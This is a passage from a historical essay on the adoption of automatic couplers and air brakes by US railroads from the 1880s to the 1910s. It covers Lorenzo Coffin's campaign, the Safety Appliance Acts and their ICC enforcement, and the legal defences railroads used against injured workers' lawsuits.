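The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If one car in ten has a new coupler and the cars stand in random order, only 1 percent of couplings join two new couplers, while 18 percent join a new one to an old one. The share of mismatched couplings rises until half the cars have changed, then falls. If a mismatched coupling was more dangerous than two links and pins, a slow changeover could have hurt more men at first than no changeover. This counts against a gradual, uncoordinated change, but not against a quick change to one design.

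In 1887 the association adopted the Janney type as its standard. The brake trials probably influenced the choice. Railroad men had believed that a train needed slack in its couplings so that the engine could start the cars one after another. Gamlen notes that the trials contradicted this and showed how much the slack worsened the shocks in the caboose. Coffin rode on other test trains in Iowa and found that an engine could haul as many cars with close couplings as with loose ones. Janney's knuckles hold cars much closer together than a link does, so they now looked better for braking as well as for safety.

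The standard specified the contour, the outline of the parts that grip each other. Two couplers with the same contour will lock together even if different foundries made them and their internal mechanisms differ. They also have to meet at about the same height, which Congress addressed in 1893. But Janney's patent covered the contour, so the standard would have left every railroad dependent on one supplier. In 1888 the patent's owners, the Pittsburgh foundrymen William McConway and John Torley, waived two parts of it so that other makers could produce matching couplers without paying a license fee.

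Many makers did so. A 1908 railroad manual, which Rolly Martin Country's *1908* (2025) reproduces in part, illustrates some of the hundred or so variants of the Janney type then made. These variants coupled with one another, but their internal parts differed, so a repair shop could hardly stock spares for them all. Vantuono's *Mechanical focus*, an article in the trade magazine Railway Age, traces the contour that American railroads use today back to the association's 1888 design.

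### What a recommendation could do

According to Invention & Technology, fewer than one in ten freight cars had any kind of safety coupler in 1888, a year after the association chose its coupler. Air brakes were no more common in 1889, two years after Westinghouse eliminated the shocks.

A manager who refused to put air brakes on a fifty-car train in 1886 had a sound technical reason, given what the trials showed. After 1887 he could no longer give that reason, and after the waiver he could not cite the coupler patent either. Cost was still an obstacle, and so was the small return to any company that bought before the others did. The trials and standards settled which equipment a company should buy if it bought any, but they did not lower the cost or raise the return to early buyers.

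### Were the railroads expecting a law?

The railroads spent heavily to test equipment that most of them then did not buy. Coffin writes that during the trials he overheard a prominent man ask Rhodes why the companies were spending so much on them. Rhodes answered that men like Coffin were arousing public sentiment that would soon produce a law, "and we want to know what it will be safe to buy."

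Coffin has a stake in this story because it makes him a cause of the trials, and he concedes that it sounds egotistical. He published it about sixteen years later and says he wrote it from memory alone. He wrongly places the 1886 convention in Minneapolis. Scientific American reported that month that the car builders were meeting at Niagara Falls.

The evidence for couplers is better and does not depend on Coffin. Scientific American reported in June 1886 that Massachusetts and Michigan already had coupler laws and that New York would require an approved safety coupler on every car built after July 1. It said these laws made the search for a coupler more urgent. The association therefore chose its coupler after several states had begun to legislate. Invention & Technology judges that none of the state coupler laws of the 1880s was effective. But they gave the companies reason to expect more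 laws, possibly conflicting ones. A railroad whose cars crossed several states would have had difficulty operating if each state had approved a different coupler.

The case for brakes is less certain. Prout also writes that Coffin's agitation "forced the situation" and led the companies to act together, though he thinks both devices would eventually have come into use for technical reasons. The Burlington also had business reasons for its interest. In the spring of 1884 its officials were discussing what air brakes might save, and the western railroads that already owned them wanted a way to prevent the shocks.

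The companies' later behavior fits the remark Coffin attributes to Rhodes. A railroad that expects a law but sees little profit in the equipment has good reason to pay for tests, because it may soon have to buy a brake for every car it owns and a mistake would be very expensive, but it has no reason to buy early. Most railroads behaved this way. They might have done the same if they had wanted the brakes for their own sake and were only waiting for other companies to adopt them first, so the pattern does not prove that Coffin heard correctly.

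The standards were voluntary in the sense that nobody could penalize a company for ignoring them. But the association would have been much less likely to settle on a coupler by 1887 without any threat of legislation, given that it had put the subject off for most of the previous twenty years.

The trials also made a law easier to pass. Until the autumn of 1887, a railroad president could truthfully tell legislators that no brake on the market was safe for a long freight train. Coffin wept for joy when he saw the fifty-car train stop that September, and then set out to get a law through the Iowa legislature.

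## The campaign for a federal law, 1874–1893

Lorenzo Coffin had been arguing for safety equipment for several years when he saw the fifty-car train stop at Burlington in 1887. Lane's *Lorenzo Coffin and Railroad Safety* traces his campaign to a train journey in 1874, when Coffin, a 51-year-old farmer and minister, saw a brakeman lose two fingers while coupling a freight car. Coffin's memoir does not mention the accident and dates his interest to the early 1880s, when he often rode a line near Fort Dodge and got to know the crews. Within the industry, Matthias Forney, a locomotive designer who edited the *Railroad Gazette* in the 1870s, also pressed railroad officials to adopt safer equipment.

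Coffin joined the Iowa railroad commission in 1883. State law required the commissioners to investigate serious accidents, but they did not investigate when a trainman lost a hand or was killed. Coffin recalls that their last report before he arrived called such injuries and deaths an inevitable part of the job. Their printed report for 1882, which Williams-Searle quotes, is less resigned. In it, the commissioners said that something was wrong with the whole way of coupling cars and hoped that somebody would find a remedy. In 1884 they praised a new coupler law in Massachusetts. They soon lost their enthusiasm, and when Coffin wrote a report in 1887 calling for compulsory equipment, his colleagues left him to sign it alone.

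Coffin wrote to every religious and family newspaper in the country, once taking more than two thousand letters to the post office in a day, and he spoke at the car builders' conventions for five or six years. According to American Heritage's *Lorenzo Coffin*, railroad managers called him the "Air-Brake Fanatic". When an official of the Chicago and Alton Railroad told him the brakes cost too much, Coffin shouted that the company was still paying its regular 8 percent dividend.

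### Estimating the national toll

There was no national count, so Coffin estimated the national toll from the figures that Iowa's railroads had to report to his commission. He multiplied them by the ratio of the country's railroad mileage to Iowa's, which he took from *Poor's Manual*, a railroad directory.

Lane reports that 101 railroad employees were killed and 564 injured in Iowa in 1888. Iowa had about a twentieth of the country's track, so Coffin's method would have given about 2,000 deaths and 11,300 injuries nationwide. The ICC's first count was 1,972 deaths and 20,028 injuries, so the estimate would have been very close on deaths but much too low on injuries.

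A railroad official then told Coffin to multiply by the number of locomotives instead. Many eastern lines ran far more trains on each mile of track than Iowa's did, so they had more crews at risk. Coffin agreed and worked out a new total so much higher that he was afraid to publish it in full. He does not record the number. If it was far above the mileage estimate, it must also have been far above the deaths the ICC later counted.

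He presented his estimates in the spring of 1888, by his own dating, at a conference of state railroad commissioners that the ICC had called in Washington. The ICC had invited him even though his term in Iowa had ended. When he finished, the commissioners gathered around him to protest. They did not believe that so many men were dying. The Kentucky commissioners insisted that such figures should not reach the public, and even the members from Massachusetts, the most respected board in the country, were scandalized. The figures also reflected badly on the commissioners, because if Coffin was right, most of them had failed to notice large numbers of casualties in their own states.

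The Kentucky commissioners went home and asked their railroads to report accidents to employees. Coffin recounts that the following year they announced, to their "great amazement and sorrow", that his basis had been far too low, because Kentucky's trainmen had suffered more casualties than Iowa's reports showed.

Coffin paraphrased Kentucky's report from memory, but other figures support it. Williams-Searle's numbers imply that Iowa's railroads reported injuries to about 1.8 percent of their employees in 1889. The national figure was about 2.9 percent. The Iowa commissioners had claimed without evidence that their state was safer than average, and on injuries they seem to have been right. A national estimate based on Iowa would therefore tend to be too low.

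The conference also passed a resolution. Coffin remembered it as a call for Congress to require safety appliances. Eno Center for Transportation's *President Benjamin Harrison (1889-1893)* describes it as a unanimous petition asking the ICC to find out what could be done about federal regulation of brakes and couplers. The second, milder version is more plausible, because the commissioners had just disputed the need for a law and could support an inquiry without accepting Coffin's figures.

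After the conference, Thomas Cooley, the ICC's chairman, wrote to Coffin asking for all his statistics. Coffin later heard that the ICC had passed them to President Benjamin Harrison. Harrison asked Congress for a law in his first annual message, dated December 3, 1889 in his collected *State of the Union Addresses*. He called it "a reproach to our civilization" that workmen should face as much danger as soldiers in wartime. The ICC published its first full count only in 1890, so Harrison may well have relied on estimates like Coffin's. He repeated the request in 1890 and 1891.

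The official count gave supporters of a law figures that the companies themselves had supplied. The injury rate depended heavily on which employees a writer included, since injuries were about three times as common among trainmen as among railroad employees in general. When Congressman Henry Cabot Lodge argued for a law in 1892, he used the trainmen's rate and compared their losses with an army's. The Iowa commissioners had for years produced a lower rate by dividing casualties among all employees, including clerks and station agents. Williams-Searle recalculates Iowa's 1889 injury rate without office and track workers and gets 7.2 percent instead of 1.8. He appears to divide all the reported injuries by about a quarter of the workforce, which makes his rate somewhat too high, since other employees were injured too.

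### Why the brotherhoods changed their position

Few of the trainmen Coffin was campaigning for demanded automatic couplers or air brakes in the 1870s and most of the 1880s. One reason was that they took pride in dangerous work.

They also had a practical reason to keep the link and pin. Veterans feared that automatic couplers would make their work easier to learn, so companies could replace them more quickly in a strike. Strikers could stop a freight yard by stealing the coupling pins, and threaten strikebreakers with the heavy oak clubs that brakemen used to drive the pins in. An automatic coupler needed neither the pins nor the clubs. The veterans' fear was reasonable, since the locomotive engineers' journal reported in 1890 that cars with automatic couplers had greatly helped the New York Central's replacement workers during a strike.

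The brotherhoods' bargaining strategy also discouraged complaints about equipment. They told companies and the public that their members were sober, skilled men who could avoid accidents. When engineers struck against the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy in 1888, they put up a broadside warning passengers against "The Great American Scab Route" and its incompetent crews. Having stressed their members' skill, the brotherhoods could not easily argue that even the best brakeman needed a safer coupler. The emphasis on skill also encouraged members to blame injured men for their injuries, and many did.

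Williams-Searle finds several reasons why this attitude weakened around the end of the 1880s. The most important may be that injured men could no longer expect to keep working. Railroads had once taken back brakemen who had lost a finger, and some had given badly injured men lighter work as watchmen or flagmen. By the end of the decade, most companies would not hire a trainman with even a slight disability. Managers thought such men worked slowly, made passengers nervous, and might blame an old injury on a new accident.

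Under this policy, a crushed finger could end a man's career. E. B. Jessup was one of the men it affected. A coupling accident on the Chicago and North Western crushed his leg in 1884, and doctors amputated his foot. An officer of the company promised him work as a fireman once he recovered. When Jessup arrived at Eagle Grove, Iowa, to start, there was no job for him because the officer in charge was "determined not to put any more cripples on the engines."

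Relief funds also turned trainmen against the companies. The Baltimore and Ohio set one up in 1880, the Pennsylvania in 1886, and the Burlington in 1889. Officially these were voluntary insurance schemes, but companies deducted contributions from wages and could dismiss a man who refused to join. A member who lost his job also lost what he had paid in. To claim a benefit he had to give up his right to sue, and a surgeon employed by the railroad decided whether he qualified.

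The companies' funds threatened the brotherhoods, because insurance was one of the main reasons to join a brotherhood. Edward O'Shea, an officer of the Brotherhood of Railroad Brakemen, complained that his members could not afford to pay into two schemes and called the companies' version "a delusion and a snare." The brotherhoods had their own financial reason to want fewer accidents, because their insurance funds had to pay members who lost a hand or a foot.

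Rising casualties also mattered, but they do not explain the timing. Iowa's worst year of the 1880s was 1882, when the commissioners reported that 2.9 percent of railroad employees had been injured, up from 0.7 percent in 1880. The brotherhoods began to pursue legislation seriously only about seven years later. By then the work was probably no more dangerous than in 1882, but an injury was likely to have worse consequences for a worker, and casualty figures were becoming public.

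In 1889 more than ten thousand members of the Brotherhood of Railroad Brakemen signed a petition to the ICC for a safety law. The engineers' brotherhood also supported a law, though its members did not couple cars and its journal was reporting how useful the new couplers were to strikebreakers. Coffin had helped persuade the engineers. He wrote hundreds of letters to the brotherhoods' journals and told the engineers that their real enemies were the owners who allowed brakemen to die. By 1892 he was meeting with the railroad commissioners on behalf of both the conductors and the brakemen, who had renamed their organization the Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen.

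Coffin had campaigned for years before the brotherhoods joined him. They brought more than a hundred thousand members who ran trains for a living and could vote, support that no reformer could supply alone. They were also getting used to politics. The Congressional Record for February 10, 1893 lists lodges of trainmen and firemen in Montana among the petitioners asking the Senate to open the Chicago World's Fair on Sundays.

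### State laws

Like the other state laws of that decade, the Massachusetts coupler law of 1884 had little effect. It required safety or automatic couplers only on new and repaired cars, so a railroad could run its old cars unchanged until they needed repair.

Coffin's Iowa law was stricter. He spent about a month drafting it in the winter of 1889–90 and showed each section to judges of the state supreme court, because he worried that a court might later find the law unconstitutional. Only seven members of the Iowa House voted against it, and nobody in the state senate did. It took effect in three stages:

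- from 1890, railroads had to fit safety or automatic couplers to any car they repaired;
- by January 1893, every train had to have enough air-braked cars for the engineer to stop it from the locomotive;
- after January 1, 1895, every car used in Iowa had to have a safety or automatic coupler.

Nebraska copied the bill, and Coffin believed it passed the copy word for word.

The last requirement affected railroads well beyond Iowa, because it applied to every car a railroad used in the state, including cars borrowed from other companies. A railroad crossing Iowa would have to persuade the owners of those cars to change the couplers, turn the cars away at the border, or move the freight to other cars. Companies outside Iowa would have to change the couplers on any car that might end up there, which on a connected network could be almost any car they owned.

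If several states passed such laws, the companies would also face different deadlines and definitions. The car builders' choice of the Janney type in 1887 made conflicting rules less likely but did not prevent them, because each state could still decide which couplers to approve. A company operating in ten states might reasonably prefer one federal rule to ten state ones, even if it would have preferred no rule at all.

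### Did the railroads want a federal law?

The American Railway Association, an organization of railroad companies, reportedly came to support a federal law in 1893 because it wanted one standard instead of varying state rules. This account comes from *This Day in Labor History*, a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post based on Aldrich's book *Safety First*.

This is hard to reconcile with what railroad executives had told Congress. The Senate held hearings on February 10 and 17 and March 2, 1892, according to the catalogue record for *Automatic Couplers and Power Brakes* (U.S. Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce), and the House committee held several of its own. Coffin writes that many presidents, general managers and master mechanics attended the House hearings and that all of them opposed the bill. Most admitted that automatic couplers were desirable and would come into use, but they objected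 to any legislation on the subject.

George Roberts, president of the Pennsylvania Railroad, told the Senate committee that his company approved of everything in the bill and was fitting couplers and brakes so quickly that it would finish before the proposed deadline. He argued that Congress should leave the matter to railroad men, who knew better than anyone else what their employees' safety required. Senator Isham Harris of Tennessee was so impressed that he picked up his hat to go. When the chairman, Shelby Cullom of Illinois, suggested that he hear the other side first, Harris replied that he had heard enough.

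Roberts's argument left out the companies that were doing nothing. The Pennsylvania would still have to haul their unequipped cars, and a law would have forced those companies to equip them. Coffin reports that several northern railroads had by then spent large sums on the equipment, but cars from other lines still put their crews in danger. He publicized this as an injustice to the more progressive companies, and it became one of his most useful arguments. He writes that the lines controlled by the Vanderbilt family never opposed him and privately encouraged him to keep going.

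The companies also complained of the expense. According to Invention & Technology, their lobbyists quoted Congress a cost of $25 to $30 million, which works out at roughly $25 to $30 per freight car. This estimate was probably too low, even though opponents of a law would normally exaggerate its cost. Fishlow's later figure was about three times as high, and Coffin thought the total was at least $100 million. The lobbyists may have counted only part of the work, such as the couplers.

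Southern railroads were the most hostile to the bill. Coffin heard their representatives say openly that they would defeat it even if it cost them thousands of dollars. People in Washington also repeated a remark that black workers were cheaper than couplers and brakes, though the original wording was cruder. Coffin attributed it to someone on the opposing side but did not know who, or whether the speaker was a member of Congress. Supporters of the bill repeated it widely because it made the companies look heartless.

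The two accounts can both be partly true because the companies were not united. An association could prefer one federal law to differing state laws while many of its members kept fighting the bill. The House first passed a bill in July 1892, so any change of position in 1893 came when a federal law already looked likely. By then, the companies' choice was increasingly between one federal law and a growing number of state laws. The state laws probably weakened some companies' opposition, but nothing in Coffin's account of the final weeks suggests that the industry as a whole wanted the bill to pass.

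### The votes in Congress

Coffin's bill failed in its first Congress (1889–1891), when Harrison's Republicans controlled both houses. Near the end of the last session, the congressman in charge of the bill stood in front of Speaker Thomas Reed all night with the text in his hand, waiting for permission to bring it up, but Reed never called on him.

Democrats won the next House and endorsed a railroad safety law in their 1892 platform. The House passed a bill on July 8, 1892 with little opposition. But John O'Neill, a Missouri congressman, had rewritten it with the ICC's secretary without telling Coffin, and Cullom's Senate committee voted it down. Cullom told Coffin he would try again if Coffin restored the earlier text. Coffin worked on it for two days and nights. After about three hours of discussion, the committee members sent the new version to the full Senate but would not promise to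 vote for it.

This account is Coffin's, and he gives the ICC's staff very little credit. He and the secretary were rivals for recognition, and he notes with some irritation that the Massachusetts legislature later thanked the secretary for getting the bill through.

The Senate debated the bill section by section for most of a week and passed it on February 11, 1893, by 39 votes to 10 (Voteview, *52nd Congress > Senate > Vote 144*, citing the Congressional Record). Harris of Tennessee and Arthur Gorman of Maryland led the opposition. Because the Senate had replaced the whole text, the House had to vote again, with three weeks left before that Congress ended.

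A determined minority could easily use up three weeks. The House could do little business without a quorum, a majority of its members, and many stayed away. The Congressional Record shows fewer than ninety of the more than three hundred members present at an evening session on February 10. When the safety bill came up on February 21, its opponents kept the House sitting all night. They repeatedly moved to adjourn while the sergeant-at-arms searched Washington in a storm for absent members. Toward morning Speaker Charles Crisp offered to allow a vote on a day when the House could suspend its rules. That would prevent most delaying tactics, but the bill would then need a two-thirds majority.

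The opponents had also produced telegrams from railroad employees in the South, who told their congressmen that practical railroad men did not want the law. Members read these aloud in the House, and Coffin thought they were having an effect. Fifteen years earlier, the telegrams would have fairly described what many trainmen thought. By 1893 Coffin could answer them with the brotherhoods' resolutions, which he printed in a small pamphlet and put on every member's desk. George Wise of Virginia, who was managing the bill, held the pamphlet over his head and told the House that the telegrams read as if one person had dictated them all.

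The House voted on February 27, and by Coffin's count the bill received five votes more than the two-thirds it needed. One of the Iowans, Walter Hayes, voted against it, and Coffin credits the railroad men of Hayes's district with driving him from office. Hayes, a Democrat, lost his seat in 1894, when Democrats lost heavily nearly everywhere, so he might have lost it anyway.

Harrison signed the bill, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* (U.S. Congress), on March 2, 1893, two days before he left office. Lane writes that Harrison gave the pen to Coffin, but by Coffin's own account, the president's private secretary told him the ICC's secretary had already asked for it.

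## The Safety Appliance Act and its enforcement, 1893–1910

Before signing the bill, Harrison asked his attorney general, William Miller, to review it because the railroads had sent a last protest. Edward Moseley, the ICC secretary who competed with Coffin for the credit, visited Miller and learned that a large group of railroad lawyers had already been there. Miller told Moseley that he disliked the bill because "it is not half strong enough." Moseley recalled this sixteen years later in a letter to Miller, which the admiring biography *Edward A. Moseley* reprints. The ICC left enforcement to Moseley, who spent much of the next decade finding the Act's weak points and helping Congress fix them.

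### What each clause did

Congress wrote the law in eight short sections. Under Section 1, from January 1, 1898, a railroad could not use a locomotive in interstate traffic without a power brake on its driving wheels and the equipment to work the train's brakes. A "sufficient number" of the train's cars also had to have power brakes so that the engineer could control its speed without brakemen using the hand brakes. ICC commissioner McChord explained in *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (1913) that the purpose was to stop men falling from car roofs or striking overhead obstructions.

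This was a performance standard, but it was much vaguer than the car builders' conditions of 1888, because Congress specified no stopping distance or speed and did not define "sufficient". One advantage of the vagueness was that a railroad could comply before it had fitted every car with brakes, by putting its braked cars behind the engine.

Section 2 took effect on the same date and covered every car. Each had to have couplers "coupling automatically by impact", which workers could also uncouple without going between the cars. Congress did not name the Janney type, so a railroad could buy any design that met these requirements. Moseley wrote on March 18, 1893, that supporters of the link-and-pin type were still in a final struggle with supporters of couplers like Janney's, and that he did not care who won as long as nobody had to go between the cars.

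Moseley was writing to George Crocker, a Massachusetts railroad commissioner who had drafted an earlier version of the bill, and the two men already disagreed about what section 2 meant. Moseley argued that a railroad's couplers had to lock automatically with those on every car it hauled, including other companies' cars. That was surely the intention, but the section does not state it explicitly, and Moseley admitted that he would have preferred Crocker's draft.

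Both sections applied to the railroad that ran the train, whoever owned the cars. This addressed the problem of interchange, because after the deadline no interstate railroad could lawfully haul the cars of a company that refused to buy automatic couplers. Under Section 3, a railroad that had equipped enough of its own cars to comply could also refuse any car that lacked brakes compatible with its own. Without that right, a railroad that refused cars might have faced a legal complaint, since common carriers generally had to accept the freight people offered them.

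Section 3 had no starting date, so a railroad that equipped its cars early could immediately refuse unequipped cars from other lines. Few could afford to do so in 1893, but the threat of refusal became more believable as the deadline approached and more railroads were able to make it.

Section 4 required secure grab irons, or handholds, on the ends and sides of every car from July 1, 1895. Few cars had them. They were much simpler to fit than couplers, and they gave men something to hold while the job still required going between cars.

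Section 5 set out how to choose a standard height for drawbars. Two couplers of the same shape will not lock if one is much higher than the other, and a car rides lower when it is loaded. Congress gave the American Railway Association ninety days to choose a height for freight cars and the maximum difference allowed between loaded and empty ones. If the association failed, the ICC had to choose by July 1, 1894. The standard would bind every railroad from July 1, 1895. McDonald notes that the ICC issued its order on June 6, 1893, using the association's proposal. The industry was able to decide a technical question it understood better than Congress did, but it could not put off the decision the way the car builders had long put off the question of couplers.

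Section 6 set a penalty of $100 for each violation. Federal attorneys had to sue when they received sworn information of a violation, and the ICC had to pass on to them any it knew of. William Jennings Bryan, then a congressman from Nebraska, cited a letter from the railroad side in the House debate that put the cost of the equipment at $75 a car. If that figure was about right, a single penalty cost more than equipping the car, and the railroad risked another each time it hauled the car unequipped.

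The penalty was much weaker for brakes than for couplers. As section 6 was worded, a railroad that hauled fifty cars with link-and-pin couplers committed fifty violations and owed $5,000, while one that ran a fifty-car train with too few brakes apparently committed one violation and owed $100.

Section 7 let the ICC extend the deadlines for good cause after a full hearing. Courts had often held that a brakeman who saw a dangerous coupler and went on working had assumed the risk and could not recover damages. Section 8 removed that defense when unlawful equipment injured a worker, even if he had known about the violation and kept his job. Railroads therefore faced lawsuits from injured workers as well as penalties, and a worker could sue even if no inspector had noticed the violation.

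### Missing the deadline

By McChord's figures, about 300,000 of the railroads' 1.3 million cars and locomotives had automatic couplers in 1893. That is about 23 percent, up from roughly 10 percent of freight cars around 1890. Some companies had evidently started buying automatic couplers before the law passed, either for their own reasons or because they expected it.

Then a depression began. The number of trainmen at work fell from 179,636 in 1893 to 157,731 in 1895, according to figures McDonald reprints. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* attributes the delay that followed to hard times, when the companies could not afford to take unequipped cars out of service.

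On December 23, 1897, nine days before the deadline, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) gave two more years to the railroads that had petitioned it. *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2* also required them to report twice a year on how much equipment they had fitted. By the middle of 1898, according to *Invention & Technology*, 68 percent of cars had safety couplers. If the ICC had held to the original date, about a third of the country's cars would have been illegal to haul in interstate traffic, which would have hurt shippers as well as the railroads that had done least to comply.

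Late in 1899 many railroads asked for another year. Representatives of the brotherhoods also attended the hearing. On December 21 the Interstate Commerce Commission ruled on *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time* and allowed seven months, to August 1, 1900. Hard times are a poor excuse for this second delay, since the number of trainmen had by then recovered to 178,851, almost the level of 1893. Railroads that had met the first deadline gained nothing by it, and their crews went on coupling other companies' old cars for two years and seven months longer than Congress had planned.

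The ICC granted both extensions, although some later histories credit Congress with them. The July 1, 1895, deadline applied only to handholds and drawbar heights, but other histories give it as the original deadline for the whole Act.

The law probably made the railroads adopt automatic couplers faster. The share of equipment with them rose by about four percentage points a year between 1890 and 1893 and by about nine a year between 1893 and 1898, even though the later period included a depression that left companies little money for new cars. These figures are rough, because McChord counts locomotives along with cars. The comparison may also understate the effect of legislation, since railroads may have bought some of their couplers before 1893 because they expected it.

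Train brakes became almost as widespread as automatic couplers. *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, an extract from an old railroad textbook, reports that under 12 percent of cars and locomotives had them in 1889 and over 98 percent did in 1910.

By 1913 McChord was arguing that the equipment had repaid the railroads handsomely, because crews assembled and moved trains faster and the much heavier trains of the time would have been impossible without it. The average freight train carried 184 tons in 1893 and 383 in 1911. As a regulator, McChord had an interest in this conclusion, and the companies had also bought heavier cars, which could explain part of the increase. Still, one would expect such a gain from equipment that is worth little until nearly every car has it.

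### Inspection and prosecution

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had to check that safety equipment worked, as well as that it was installed, because a coupler that had rusted open protected nobody. It appointed its first inspector in 1899, while the second extension was still under discussion. It adopted written rules in April 1901 and revised them at the start of 1903, according to the catalogue record for its *Rules for inspection of safety appliances* (1903). By 1913 it had 31 inspectors for the railroads' 2.4 million or so cars and locomotives, or some 77,000 for each inspector.

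In 1904, the first year with complete records and almost four years after the law took full effect, inspectors found defective safety equipment on about 312 of every 1,000 cars they examined. By 1911 the figure was about 45. The inspectors did not choose cars at random, so the figures may not describe the whole fleet in either year. Still, a sevenfold drop is hard to attribute to a change in which yards they visited.

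*A Digest of Decisions Under the Federal Safety Appliance and Hours of Service Acts* (Kent, 1915), a collection of court rulings compiled for the ICC, shows how the government brought a case. An inspector noted a defect on a car in a yard and copied the car's waybill to prove where its freight was going. He then waited for the railroad to move the car, because the offense was hauling or using it. The ICC sent the evidence to a federal attorney. The suits were civil, so the government had to show only that a violation was more likely than not.

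Government inspectors did not warn the railroad about defects before a car left. In a 1909 Ohio case, inspectors testified that their instructions forbade it. A federal appeals court accepted the practice in 1913, reasoning that the government could hardly ever prove a violation if inspectors had to report defects first. But crews sometimes worked on cars that an inspector knew were dangerous. In 1909 Judge Orr told a Pennsylvania jury that inspectors had no legal duty to speak up, but that he thought "common ordinary honesty" required it.

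McDonald describes the ICC's approach as cooperative rather than confrontational from the beginning. The drawbar standard and the two extensions fit that description, but it is hard to reconcile with inspectors watching a defective car leave the yard so that they could sue over it.

Kent lists penalty cases against dozens of railroads, from the Santa Fe and the Pennsylvania to a narrow-gauge line in Nevada County, California. He includes only cases in which a court interpreted the law, so his list does not give the total number of suits. Moseley boasted in an undated letter that the government had "never lost a case". If that was true when he wrote it, it cannot have stayed true for long, because Kent's list includes a case in which an appeals court reversed a judgment against the Chicago and North Western.

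In the same letter, replying to a complaint from a railroad's lawyer, Moseley wrote that a car repairer could have prevented every one of that company's violations with a few cents' worth of material and a few moments' work. The low cost of repairs may explain how so few inspectors had any effect. If a repair cost 25 cents in all, a $100 penalty made it worth doing whenever the chance of being caught was above one in 400. The true threshold was higher because the railroad also had to pay its own men to find the defects, but a small risk of a penalty could still make a good deal of maintenance worthwhile.

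### The 1903 Act

The Interstate Commerce Commission could not enforce the brake rule, McChord explained, because the word "sufficient" was too indefinite. In January 1903 the Senate printed the commission's forty-two-page *Reports of inspectors showing condition and defects of train or power brakes* (1903), which covered certain railroads.

The original Act also covered only cars "used in moving interstate traffic". A railroad could argue that this excluded an empty car on a siding or a car on a local trip. The question that Moseley and Crocker had disagreed about also reached the courts. In August 1902 a federal appeals court ruled against a brakeman who had lost a hand while coupling a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but of types that would not lock together. The court held that this was lawful. It also held that a locomotive was not a car under the Act.

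Congress did not wait for the Supreme Court, which reversed that decision in December 1904. On March 2, 1903, ten years to the day after the first Act, it passed the second Safety Appliance Act (U.S. Congress 1903), which took effect that September. It made these changes:

- the rules now covered every train, locomotive, tender and car on any railroad engaged in interstate commerce, whatever a particular car was carrying;
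- the coupler rule applied whether or not the two couplers were of the same make or type;
- at least half the cars in a train had to have power brakes that the engineer was actually using;
- the ICC could raise that minimum after a hearing.

Street railways stayed exempt, as did trains of four-wheel cars and some low logging cars that Congress had excused in 1896. Three days later, Congressman Irving Wanger wrote to Moseley that the bill had seemed dead until Moseley brought its supporters together. Wanger added that both houses had passed an incomplete version of the coupler clause and corrected it at Moseley's suggestion. This was a thank-you letter, so it may overstate Moseley's role. But Moseley was in charge of enforcement and was well placed to know which words railroad lawyers were using to escape the law.

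The brake clause replaced a vague word with a number, and it also affected how crews assembled trains. A car's brakes counted toward the minimum only if the engineer operated them, so a braked car behind one without an air pipe did not count. After September 1903, if only half the cars in a train had brakes, yard crews had to put all the braked cars together at the front.

The ICC raised the minimum share of a train's cars with working air brakes to 75 percent in an order of November 15, 1905, and to 85 percent in an order of June 6, 1910, which took effect that September. For a fifty-car train, this meant 38 cars and then 43. Almost every car had brakes by 1910, so the second order can't have forced many companies to buy them. It mainly required companies to keep the brakes connected and in repair. In a later U.S. Supreme Court case, for example, a railroad had run trains past a repair station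 to Buffalo with some of their air brakes out of order. The Federal Railroad Administration's *United States Safety Appliance Standards and Power Brake Requirements* (1977) kept the 85 percent minimum.

### The 1910 Act

Men still climbed on freight cars after 1903, and the steps, ladders and handholds differed from car to car. A brakeman reaching for a handhold in the dark might not find it where he expected. McChord called this lack of uniformity a danger in itself.

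The third Safety Appliance Act (U.S. Congress 1910), approved on April 14, required secure steps and working hand brakes on every car from July 1, 1911, and secure ladders, running boards and roof handholds on cars that needed them. It gave the ICC six months to set the number, dimensions and position of these fittings. The 1893 Act had set performance standards instead. A coupler of any design can be judged by whether it locks on impact, but a ladder is safest when it is the same as every other ladder. The Master Car Builders' Association already had recommended standards for these fittings. The 1910 Act made standards for them compulsory, seventeen years after Congress had done the same for couplers and brakes.

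The ICC issued its detailed order in October 1910 and replaced it in March 1911. The ICC gave owners of existing cars between one and five more years to comply, depending on the fitting, but any car that went in for extensive repairs before then had to meet the new standards. This let railroads do much of the work when a car was already in the shop. Unlike the Massachusetts coupler law of 1884, the ICC's rule also set a final date for cars that never came in.

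The 1910 Act also let a railroad haul a car with broken equipment to the nearest place that could repair it, provided the equipment had failed in use and could not be repaired on the spot. Courts had come to treat the duty to keep equipment working as absolute, so a railroad that found a broken coupler far from a shop had risked a penalty just for hauling the car there. Under the new Act, the railroad was still liable to any worker hurt by the broken equipment on the way.

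## Injury lawsuits before and after the Act, 1842–1916

Injured brakemen could sue their employers long before Congress passed a safety law, but these lawsuits gave railroads little reason to buy automatic couplers and air brakes. From the early 1840s, American courts accepted defenses that defeated most claims, and a death or injury seldom cost a company enough to justify buying the equipment. Lawsuits became a much greater threat to railroads after the Safety Appliance Act gave workers a definite rule to cite.

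### The three defenses

Nicholas Farwell drove a locomotive for the Boston and Worcester Railroad for two dollars a day. In 1837 a switchman on the same line left a switch in the wrong position, Farwell's train derailed, and he lost his right hand. A passenger hurt in the accident could have sued the company for the switchman's carelessness. When Farwell sued, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts ruled against him in *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester* (1842).

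Shaw reasoned that a man who takes a dangerous job accepts its ordinary risks, including the carelessness of other employees, and that his wages already include extra pay for those risks. He also thought that workers were well placed to protect themselves by watching one another and reporting misconduct. He applied this reasoning even to an engineer and a switchman, who seldom worked side by side.

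Other courts followed him. Under the fellow-servant rule, a worker could not recover damages for an injury caused by another employee's carelessness. Assumption of risk, the broader idea behind the rule, also covered equipment. A man who went on working when he knew, or ought to have known, that a coupler was dangerous had accepted the danger. Under contributory negligence, a worker whose own carelessness had helped cause the accident recovered nothing, even if the company was far more to blame.

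Railroads could fight an injured brakeman's lawsuit by arguing that a fellow servant had caused the injury, that the brakeman had accepted the risks of the job, or that his own negligence had contributed. According to Williams-Searle, courts treated everyone below the company president as a fellow servant. One switchman complained in 1890 that it was "utterly absurd" to expect a brakeman to judge a train dispatcher's competence, since the two had probably never met. A brakeman could hardly claim not to have known the risks, because nearly everything he did was dangerous. And if he had coupled moving cars, as yardmasters expected, the company's lawyers could cite the company rule against it.

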